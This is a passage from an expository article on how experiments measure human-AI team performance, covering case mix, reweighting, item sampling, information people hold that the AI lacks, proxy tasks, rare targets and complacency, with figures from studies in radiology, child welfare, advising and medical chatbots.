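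How often people follow the AI is poor evidence of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds of cases. They score 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33% if they override it only when it is right.

People also differ in how readily they defer to the AI, so the case mix can change who appears to be good at working with it. Riedl and Weidmann separated each participant's deference in the Bansal data from their general judgment. A deferential person does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. Deference varied between people about half as much as judgment did on the book reviews, and nearly as much on the other two tasks. A hypothetical deferential worker might decide correctly in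 98% of cases when the AI is right (t1) and 20% when it is wrong (t0), while a sceptical one scores 90% and 60%. If the AI is right on 70% of cases, the sceptic is more accurate overall, at 81% to 75%. If it is right on 95%, the deferential worker is more accurate, at 94% to 88.5%. A company could easily choose the wrong employees to work with the AI if it selects them with a test full of AI errors and the AI is usually right in their actual work.

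*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) shows how much a result can depend on the balance between helpful and harmful advice. Participants judged images for skin cancer, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, still below the AI's own accuracy. After seeing the prediction, they did better on every case where the AI was right and worse on every case where it was wrong. The losses reflect over-reliance, which means following the AI's mistakes when one would have done better alone. The 14-point gain is the net of these improvements and losses, so a set with more of the AI's errors would have shown a smaller gain or a loss.

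### Reweighting to the real case mix

If the proportions are the only problem, researchers can correct them after the experiment. They divide the cases into types, measure the team's accuracy on each type, and average the results using each type's share in real work:

T_real = q1·T1 + q2·T2 + … + qK·TK

Here T1 is the team's accuracy on the first type, q1 is that type's share of real cases, and so on for K types. The formula for team accuracy has the same structure, with "AI right" and "AI wrong" as the two types.

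An equivalent method gives each case its own weight. If a case of a certain kind had a probability π of getting into the set, it receives a weight of 1/π, so a case with a one in ten chance of selection stands for ten real ones. The estimate is

T_real ≈ Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

where yᵢ is the share of participants who answered case i correctly.

The items used by Cabrera and colleagues make a convenient example. Their simulated AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items and 30% of the difficult ones. In a mix of twelve ordinary items to every difficult one, its accuracy would match the 90% that participants had heard:

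(12/13) × 0.95 + (1/13) × 0.30 = 0.90

Weighting the participants' scores in the same way would estimate how well they would do with that mix without a longer session, provided the change in mix didn't affect how they treated each kind of item.

Reweighting requires two things. First, researchers must know how likely each type of case was to be selected, or at least each type's share in real work. If they included every malignant lesion and one benign lesion in fifty, for example, they know the selection probabilities. But if they read through reviews and kept the ones that seemed unambiguous, they would also need to have recorded how many reviews of each type they read.

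The types also have to distinguish between kinds of AI mistake, not just between "AI right" and "AI wrong", because people may catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose that people catch 70% of the AI's obvious mistakes and 10% of its subtle ones, and that the evaluation set contains equal numbers of each. Then t0 is 0.40, and with t1 at 0.95 and an AI that is right on 80% of cases, the team scores 84%. If nine in ten of the AI's mistakes in real work are subtle, t0 drops to 0.16 and the team scores 79%, slightly below the AI. Only the mix of mistakes has changed, so reweighting by the AI's accuracy alone, which an organisation can estimate fairly easily, would miss the reversal.

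The other condition is that the filter did not exclude any relevant type of case entirely. Statisticians call this positivity, because every type must have a positive probability of selection. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Transportability without positivity* as an assumption that methods for carrying a result from one population to another generally rely on. An excluded type would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and the set contains no cases of that type to weight.

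No cleverer formula can get around this, as a simple example shows. Say that a filter removed ambiguous cases, which make up 20% of real work, and that on the other 80% the team beats the AI by 5 points. The team's overall lead is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × d

where d is its lead on the ambiguous cases. If d is +10, the overall lead is 6 points. If d is −30, the team trails by 2. Both possibilities predict exactly the same data in the experiment, so the experiment can't favour either. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) makes the same point about a medical comparison, of one-drug with two-drug treatment for HIV. Where the trial has no patients of a given kind, the observed data cannot rule out rival accounts of how the treatment works for them.

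The calculation is still useful because it shows how poorly the team would have to do on the missing cases to lose its overall advantage. In this example, it would have to trail the AI by more than 20 points on ambiguous cases. Someone who knows the work may have a fair idea of whether that is plausible. If the filter had removed 5% of real cases instead, the team would have to trail by 95 points, so the exclusion would hardly matter.

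Zivich and colleagues describe two common responses to missing types of case, and consider neither ideal. The first is to restrict the target population to the types the study covered. For an AI tool, this could mean using it only on those types and leaving people to handle the rest alone, which works if staff can recognise the excluded types in advance. A clinic can usually tell in advance that a scan has severe artefacts, but not that experts would disagree about it. The second response is to leave the characteristic that defines the missing types out of the analysis, which assumes that it makes no difference.

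They propose estimating the effect from data where data exist and filling the gap with a simulation based on outside knowledge. In human-AI work, part of that knowledge is easy to get, because researchers can run the AI on the excluded cases without participants and, if the right answers are available, measure its accuracy there. They would then only have to assume a plausible range for t1 and t0. Doing this for a dataset that was dropped because the AI scored 96% would quite possibly show that the team had no advantage on it.

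Types that are present but very rare in the set cause a milder version of the problem. If only five of the set's 200 documents are handwritten, but half of an office's documents are, each of the five counts for 10% of the final estimate. The effective sample size by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is about 20, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 20 properly sampled documents. One unusual handwritten document could shift it by several points.

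*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) recommends always checking the estimated selection probabilities, because values near zero are a warning sign. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides the target population into three groups. In its medical example, the trial's rules excluded 2% of the target population, such as children and pregnant women, and another 8% would have needed extreme weights. The trial can support conclusions about the remaining 90% or so, but conclusions about the others need a sensitivity analysis, which tries out a range of assumptions. Evaluation sets for human-AI work could come with a similar breakdown.

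### Cases as a sample

Even a set with the right proportions contains only some of the cases that could have been in it. Another 20 LSAT questions from the same book would have given somewhat different scores. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised his field for neglecting this. Researchers who studied language would, for example, have many people read a list of nouns and a list of verbs, find a difference in reading speed, and conclude that nouns and verbs in general differ. Their statistics accounted for variation among readers but not for variation among nouns or among verbs.

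In statistical terms, such an analysis treats people as a random factor and words as a fixed one. *Why I Don't Use the Term "Fixed and Random Effects"* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, collects several conflicting definitions of these terms. Under one that fits this problem well, effects are fixed if they are interesting in themselves and random if we are interested in the population they come from. A school that wants to know how its pupils did on last year's exam can treat the questions as fixed. Few people who study human-AI collaboration care about 20 particular LSAT questions, so under this definition the questions in their studies are random.

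The size of the problem depends on how much the effect varies between items. Roughly, the squared standard error of the team's average advantage is

SE² ≈ σ²_people / N + σ²_items / J

for N people and J items, where each σ² is the variance of the advantage across people or across items. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term. If the advantage has a standard deviation of 20 points across items, a 20-item test has a standard error of at least 4.5 points, and a 95% interval of about ±9 points, even with a million participants. With 50 items, the interval is still almost ±6. Many of the effects in this field are smaller than that.

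Ignoring the second term makes results look more certain than they are. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations with no real effect in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and counted how often common tests found one anyway. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate, so an intended 5% would become 50% or more. A model with random item effects corrects this by letting each item have its own difficulty and its own response to the treatment, estimating how much these vary, and including that variation in the final uncertainty.

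Riedl and Weidmann applied a model of this kind to the Bansal data, pooling the different forms of AI explanation. Their estimates of the team's lead over the better of people and the AI, for new items of the same sort, were:

| Task | Items | Team's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 50 | 3.6 (1.0 to 6.6) |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 4.8 (1.0 to 7.2) |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 4.2 (−2.1 to 9.9) |

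Complementarity failed to generalise on the LSAT task because its interval, unlike the other two, includes zero. People and the AI may still have complemented each other there. The estimated lead falls between the other two, and the interval is wide mainly because the test had so few questions. If the estimate held up, about 45 questions would probably have been enough to exclude zero.

The losses from bad advice are better supported. They occurred on all 23 items that the AI got wrong (eight book reviews, eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions). The average loss was between 11 and 14 points depending on the task, and it generalises to new items in all three tasks. But each task's figure for t0 comes from only seven or eight items, so the ceilings calculated earlier are quite uncertain, and having 1,621 participants doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

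Random item effects also can't correct for how the items were filtered. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticises advice on choosing experimental materials for implicitly treating any set of them as a random or representative sample. The Bansal result generalises to "new reviews" that could have been picked by the same procedure, which means unambiguous ones on which the classifier scores 84%. Riedl and Weidmann held the AI's accuracy at its original value when they simulated new sets of items. Their intervals cover random variation in the items drawn within each group of cases, but not any difference in the mix of cases between the experiment and real use.

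### Conversations with the AI

In the Bansal experiment, people did better with the AI than alone on cases it got right, but worse on cases it got wrong, so a mix with enough AI errors would leave them worse off overall than working alone. Based on the figures above, this would happen if the AI's accuracy fell below about 63% on the book reviews or about 37% on the LSAT questions.

The chatbot users, by contrast, gained even on questions the AI could not solve, which Riedl and Weidmann defined as those it answered correctly less than half the time by itself. The average gain on these questions was 0.80 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a person's chance of a right answer from 30% to about 49%. On questions the AI could solve, the gain was 1.40, which would raise the same person's chance to about 63%. Because people gained on average in both groups, no mix of the two kinds of question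 would turn the average benefit into a loss, though a set made up mostly of questions the AI could not solve would show a smaller benefit.

This comparison needs care because Bansal's participants saw one fixed answer, which was definitely wrong on 23 items. A chatbot that solves a question 40% of the time counts as unable to solve it, but may well give the right answer in a particular conversation. Some of the gain on "unsolvable" questions could therefore come from people accepting correct answers. Riedl and Weidmann have other evidence that this doesn't explain the whole gain. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, people with the AI scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always taking the answer of whichever partner was more accurate on that question. When a person's first answer and the AI's disagreed, people also tended to keep their own answer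 when it was right and drop it when the AI's was right, considerably more often than they would have by deferring indiscriminately.

They also split the harm from AI use into two parts, much as the formula for team accuracy does. They estimated how often someone who would have been right alone ended up wrong with the AI:

P(harm) = P(AI wrong) × P(harm | AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(harm | AI right)

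The total was 12.3% of answers with the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 8.6% with GPT-4o. Users of the two models were about equally easy to mislead, with harm on 12.9% of the questions Llama got wrong and 10.0% of those GPT-4o got wrong. The main difference was that Llama was wrong more often, on 58% of questions compared with 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would have looked more harmful on a harder set of questions, even if its users were no easier to mislead.

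Most of the harm with GPT-4o came on questions where the AI was right, and it affected 5.6% of all answers, or about 8% of those questions. If that rate stayed the same on an easier set where GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, people would spoil nearly 8% of all answers, while the AI alone would get only 5% wrong. This estimate is rough because it uses simulated pairs of answers and some of the switches will be due to chance. But it suggests that conversation does not remove the ceiling on complementarity, even if it keeps people from doing worse than they would alone.

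## What real cases contain that test items leave out

Reweighting can correct the proportions of different types of case, but it assumes that people would treat a test item as they would a real case of the same type. Often they wouldn't, because whoever turns a patient or a phone call into a test item has to choose what to write down and what counts as the right answer. Real cases differ from test items in four main ways. They combine many features whose effects depend on one another. The person deciding may know things that the AI doesn't. Some important facts may still need to be collected. And the goals of the decision may conflict, or experts may disagree about the answer.

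### Many features at once

A blow to the head is usually minor, but it can be dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. How well doctors handle each feature separately doesn't show how well they handle the two together. If a clinic describes its patients by ten yes-or-no features like these, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If researchers drew 1,000 test items at random, with every combination equally likely, about 385 combinations would have no item. A set of 20 items, the size of Bansal's LSAT test, could cover at most 2% of the combinations.

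Coverage matters only for features that change the effect of assistance, so the problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. If poor handwriting lowers accuracy by 15 points whether or not people have the AI, the loss cancels out when researchers subtract the score without the AI from the score with it. If the AI's benefit is the same for every patient, researchers have only one number to estimate. If each of the ten features raises or lowers the benefit by a fixed amount, they have 11. If pairs of features also change the benefit, as with the head injury and the blood thinners, they have 56. They need all 1,024 only if the benefit for each combination can't be predicted from the others.

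Researchers rarely know in advance which features of a case change the benefit of human-AI collaboration, and finding out takes a lot of data. Estimating how much the benefit differs between two halves of a dataset takes about four times as many items as estimating the average benefit with the same precision. If only one case in ten has the feature, it takes about 11 times as many. Experiments that vary many features at once can search for these differences more efficiently, but a dataset large enough to show an average benefit may be too small to show in which cases the benefit disappears.

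When many features of a case interact, an AI trained on many similar records tends to have an advantage, because few people see enough cases to learn how each combination turns out. A general-purpose language model doesn't necessarily have this advantage. *CLIMB* (2026) tested diagnosis in patients with more than one condition. When patients had two conditions, a separate classifier identified exactly the right pair from the full record in most cases, and GPT-5.6 did worse with the same record. When a combination is rare in both the person's experience and the AI's training data, neither has an obvious advantage.

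In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a different approach to coverage, which he called representative design. Psychologists sampled people but usually invented the situations in which they tested them. In representative design, researchers also sample the situations, from the environment in which people ordinarily act. In one of Brunswik's studies, an experimenter interrupted a student at intervals during her normal activities and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

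In human-AI experiments, the nearest equivalent is a consecutive sample or a random draw from past cases. Each combination of features appears in such a sample about as often as it does in practice, so the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average benefit on cases of that kind, however many combinations exist. It also preserves the links between features. For example, people who take blood thinners are usually older.

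Some combinations of features are also much more common than others in real cases. If each of the ten features were present in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the 56 combinations with no more than two features present would account for 93% of all cases. A consecutive sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 17 of each of these combinations on average. Only about 70 cases would come from the other 968 combinations, which might include the ones where a mistake does the most harm. Representative design therefore measures typical performance well but provides too few rare cases to study the dangers in them.

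### Information only the person has

An opaque patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. A radiologist who knows about the cough has an advantage over an AI that sees only the image. An experiment that removes this kind of information makes the human look less useful.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of this information with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists saw a chest X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained only on images, partly because privacy rules make it difficult to assemble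 large collections of patients' notes.

Radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, and the researchers measured how far these estimates were from the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. The average distance was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving radiologists the history reduced it by 4.0%, or only about 0.01. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' estimates on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them.

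The effect of the AI was also about the same with and without the history, so an experiment with images alone would have produced a similar estimate of augmentation. But it would have affected the estimate of complementarity by understating how well radiologists with the AI compare with the AI alone, because the history improved radiologists' answers whether or not they had the AI, and the AI never received it.

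The AI's predictions helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them less accurate when it was uncertain. Studies measuring augmentation in this setting probably need a realistic range of AI confidence more than a realistic range of patient histories.

The 4% figure may understate the value of radiologists' extra information in ordinary work. None of the patients had previous X-rays, so radiologists had no earlier image for comparison. Treating doctors also differ in how much clinical information they provide, and some provide none.

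Extra information also helps only if people combine it well with the AI's advice. According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction and the radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Given how radiologists actually used the predictions, the researchers calculated that it would be best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

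Private information can be especially valuable when the AI makes a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced an algorithm that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The algorithm has an advantage here because the records contain hundreds of pieces of data, which workers would struggle to use systematically. But the workers also hear the call, and they can look up the records themselves.

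A technical fault then gave the algorithm some wrong inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but about 30% of the others. Of the investigated families in this range, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

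Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the calls it rated highest-risk for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all marked calls and 57% of those marked by mistake.

If an experiment had shown participants only the score and a summary based on the same faulty data, they would have had no way to notice the problem, and human oversight would have looked much less effective than it was. The result applies to errors in the algorithm's input data, though. Workers could see the correct records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit them. They might have done much worse if the algorithm had received the right data and weighed it badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and it is an open question whether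 newer staff would do as well.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to estimate how often professionals act on information that an algorithm lacks. They used data from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which specially trained advisors supported 520 students with regular meetings and an algorithm that flagged students at risk. In an example based on a real case, a student could not walk long distances because of a medical condition, and the advisor found a schedule with classrooms close together. Nothing in the algorithm's data would have indicated this problem.

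The researchers paired students who had nearly identical administrative records and then randomly swapped the advisors' actions within pairs. If advisors had acted only on the records and their actions had no effect, the swaps would not have changed how well the actions predicted students' later results. For five of the 20 kinds of action in the advisors' logs, the real actions predicted grades or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones. These five kinds made up about two-thirds of all actions (5,615 of 8,385).

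That is weaker evidence than it may appear. The two-thirds figure counts every action of the five kinds, whatever the advisor's reason for taking it. Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expertise. For example, recommending a schedule could pass just because students who plan to return are more likely to ask for one. The comparison also used records from when students enrolled, and their latest grades might have given an algorithm some of the information the advisors had. However, the advisors' written comments describe students' finances and personal circumstances, which is separate evidence that the advisors used private information.

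The trial also shows that results can depend heavily on the setting. At Georgia State, the programme raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%, but it had no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions in the trial.

Private information gives people an advantage only while the AI lacks access to it. If a hospital connects its AI to patients' notes, radiologists lose part of that advantage, and a study done before the change may overstate what they add.

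### Information nobody has gathered yet

A written medical case usually contains the facts needed to solve it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that a clinician assembled and completed the case before the AI received it. In a real consultation, somebody has to find those facts, and this is a large part of diagnosis. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one finally accepted.

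In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public have to pass on the facts of a case to an LLM. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants then listed the medical conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

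When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose about equally well and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Using the models therefore did not improve people's choices, and it made them worse at naming conditions.

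Users often gave the AI incomplete information, and their answers often left out relevant conditions that the AI had mentioned. Averaged across the three models, the AI mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. That was about 26 percentage points below the models' success rate when given the full scenario, and the success rate of participants' answers was at least another 34 points lower. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

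These participants at least had the relevant facts in writing. Real patients may not realise that a recent journey or a missed dose matters, though they can also describe their own symptoms and have more reason to take care. With only ten scenarios, the exact figures could easily differ for other conditions, but the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. Language models playing the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores on this task. How well people did when using the models was also largely uncorrelated with the models' accuracy on medical exam questions about the same conditions.

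The three models date from 2024. Current models are much more capable, but they also do worse when they aren't given all the facts. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the best model diagnosed 69% of cases correctly with full information and 35% when it had to seek the information itself. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested reasoning separately from questioning by giving every model the transcript of an interview by the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, which had still failed to ask for some of the evidence. The models scored 9.9 to 27.6 points lower with the transcript than with the full written case, and GPT Luna 6 fell from 83.9% to 56.3%. In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree and learned less from each.

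Some missing facts reduce accuracy more than others. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory results or imaging, and measured how much a model's accuracy fell. A similar test of people, with and without AI, would show which omissions from an evaluation set matter most for collaboration.

AI models' weakness in asking questions comes partly from how developers set them up. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that begin with a vague or reassuring message. In one, a patient who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. They tried each case on three models, and in 9 of the 12 combinations the first reply included self-care advice. When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the first replies did. Even with the instruction, however, only one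 of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The researchers chose the cases to demonstrate the problem and ran each only once per model and condition, so 9 in 12 is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

Missing information makes an AI less useful than its test score suggests. A trained clinician, who can interview and examine the patient, probably has an advantage over an AI that relies on a description. A layperson does not, because they may not know which facts matter. The size of the clinician's advantage is less certain, because the drops in accuracy above are for models, and clinicians would also do worse without a complete case description.

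### Conflicting goals and disputed answers

Two people can agree completely on the facts and still reasonably make different decisions. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist recommends treatment or follow-up when

p / (1 − p) > c_FP / c_FN

where p is the probability of disease, c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN is the cost of a false negative. If p is 20%, the left side is 0.25. A radiologist who considers a missed disease ten times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up will recommend follow-up, because 0.25 is more than 0.1. One who considers it three times as bad will not, because 0.25 is less than 0.33. An answer key that contains only "disease" or "no disease" will mark one of them wrong, even though they differ only in how they value the two errors.

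The hotline workers in Allegheny County faced a similar problem. The algorithm predicts certain outcomes for a child, but De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that workers also have to consider the agency's resources and any recent investigation of the family. Workers investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. A worker may therefore trust a family's high score and still have a good reason not to investigate.

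Even an outcome that sounds clearly bad may not be bad. Schechtman and colleagues used re-enrolment as one measure of success, but some students left Georgia State for a college that suited them better or for a valuable opportunity elsewhere. By that measure, an advisor who helped such a student leave would have failed.

Test designers usually remove disagreement. The three doctors who wrote Bean's scenarios revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Agarwal and colleagues kept the disputed cases, but because most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, their answer key still depended on expert opinion. When they tried other ways of turning those opinions into yes-or-no answers, the answers matched the original key in at least 88.9% of cases. Their main conclusions still held, and other studies could run the same check.

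Conflicting goals favour neither the human nor the AI, because no score can show which is better unless people agree on what counts as success. A test that measures a single goal may still seem to favour the AI, because developers can train an AI to predict exactly the outcome the test measures, while a worker who also considers other goals will lose points for doing so.

### Proxy tasks

Researchers sometimes replace the real decision with a proxy task, a simpler task meant to show how people would perform on the real one. A common proxy is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide, assuming that people who understand an AI will also use it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared this proxy with an actual decision, using the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI for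 both.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw each meal's fat content and predicted whether the AI would classify it as above a certain percentage. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation either showed four similar meals that the AI placed in the same category or listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

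| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy with similar meals / ingredients | 64% / 64% | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

The proxy wrongly predicted which explanation people would prefer when making decisions, and it did not show the difference in how well they caught the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw the ingredients. Overall accuracy differed little because the AI was right in 75% of cases, and in those cases people did about equally well with either explanation (78% and 81%). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

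The researchers think the tasks produced different results because predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip them. A third study supports this, though it involved only 11 people. Participants made the actual decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

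## How people behave differently outside the experiment

Reweighting by the AI's accuracy also assumes that the team's accuracy when the AI is right (t1) and when it is wrong (t0) stays the same outside the experiment. There is good evidence that it often doesn't. People search less thoroughly for things they rarely find, and they trust an AI more when it is rarely wrong. They may act differently when they know that no patient depends on their answer, and their skill changes with practice.

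### Rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. People missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%, according to Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Kunar describes a model in which it has two causes. People stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and eye-tracking shows that they more often fail to look at the target at all. They also want stronger evidence before saying that a target is present.

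Wanting stronger evidence is often sensible. By Bayes' rule,

odds of cancer after the scan = odds before the scan × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the scan's appearance is if the woman has cancer than if she doesn't. If half the women have cancer, the odds before the scan are 1 to 1. If one in a hundred has it, they are 1 to 99, and the evidence has to be 99 times as strong to justify the same decision. A radiologist who treated a clinic's patients like the cases in a half-cancer test set would recall far too many healthy women.

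Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but missed 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

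False alarms went the other way, from 20% of the cancer-free mammograms in the clinic to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance. Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether the radiologists had only become more lenient. It measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart by

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A change in leniency alone leaves d′ the same. Here it works out at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, which suggests that the radiologists also searched less effectively in the clinic. With 100 test cases, however, a gap of that size could also be chance.

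The two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers, since radiologists in the session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what looked like real patients. They add that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with realistic rates would need thousands of normal mammograms.

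A dataset with the right overall rate of targets may still not reproduce the effect, because people respond to how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The researcher Stephen Mitroff points out that a particular sign of breast cancer can be about ten times rarer than breast cancer itself.

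Computer advice can make the problem worse. In an experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues that Kunar describes, people looked for a letter T among many Ls while a program marked likely places. A mark in the wrong place did more harm when Ts were rare than when they were common. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) used mammograms instead of letters in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. In this line of experiments, correct marks helped people find rare cancers, but people missed many more when the program marked the wrong place or marked nothing.

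*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) found that people relied too much on a program even when it showed a written message beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present", instead of a bright mark on the image. Bright marks might still be part of the problem, because they are hard to ignore. The program flagged 20 of the 30 mammograms that contained a cancer and 90 of the 270 normal ones. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as an alert, rather than on every mammogram to say either "present" or "absent".

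In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 78 participants to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with predictions from an AI that was right on about 93% of pairs. The researchers varied the share of pairs that showed different people, setting it at 50%, 10% or 5%. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between these conditions, although participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

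That is weak evidence that the rarity of mismatches is harmless. When only 5% of cases are mismatches, someone who answers "match" every time scores 95%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch the mismatches. Each participant saw only two mismatches in that condition, too few to measure this well. Kokje and colleagues also note that people did miss more of the rare mismatches in an earlier experiment, which gave them feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people in a short session may never learn how rare mismatches are. If so, an experiment could use a realistic rate and still not show how people behave when they know mismatches are rare.

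Enrichment can therefore bias the measured benefit of AI in either direction. In the study by Evans and colleagues, a perfect detector could have raised the share of cancers found by only 12 percentage points in the session but by 30 in the clinic, so an experiment under the session's conditions might well understate how many extra cancers AI would find. For false alarms, enrichment instead overstates the benefit. In the enriched mammogram study described earlier, AI had far more false alarms to prevent than it would in ordinary screening.

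### Complacency

A person who checks an AI's answers for mistakes is also looking for rare targets. Complacency means checking less carefully because the AI has been reliable. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants first completed a round where the AI was always right and received feedback on their own performance. These participants then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it started to give wrong answers. In another experiment, people relied more on the more accurate of two AI systems even when nobody had told them how accurate either was.

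Professionals do this too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

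| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how little a second reader may add when the first one is wrong and sounds credible. The gap between the columns isn't a measure of harm, because the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same mammograms without AI. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. Radiologists might well be even less alert with a product that was wrong on 3%.

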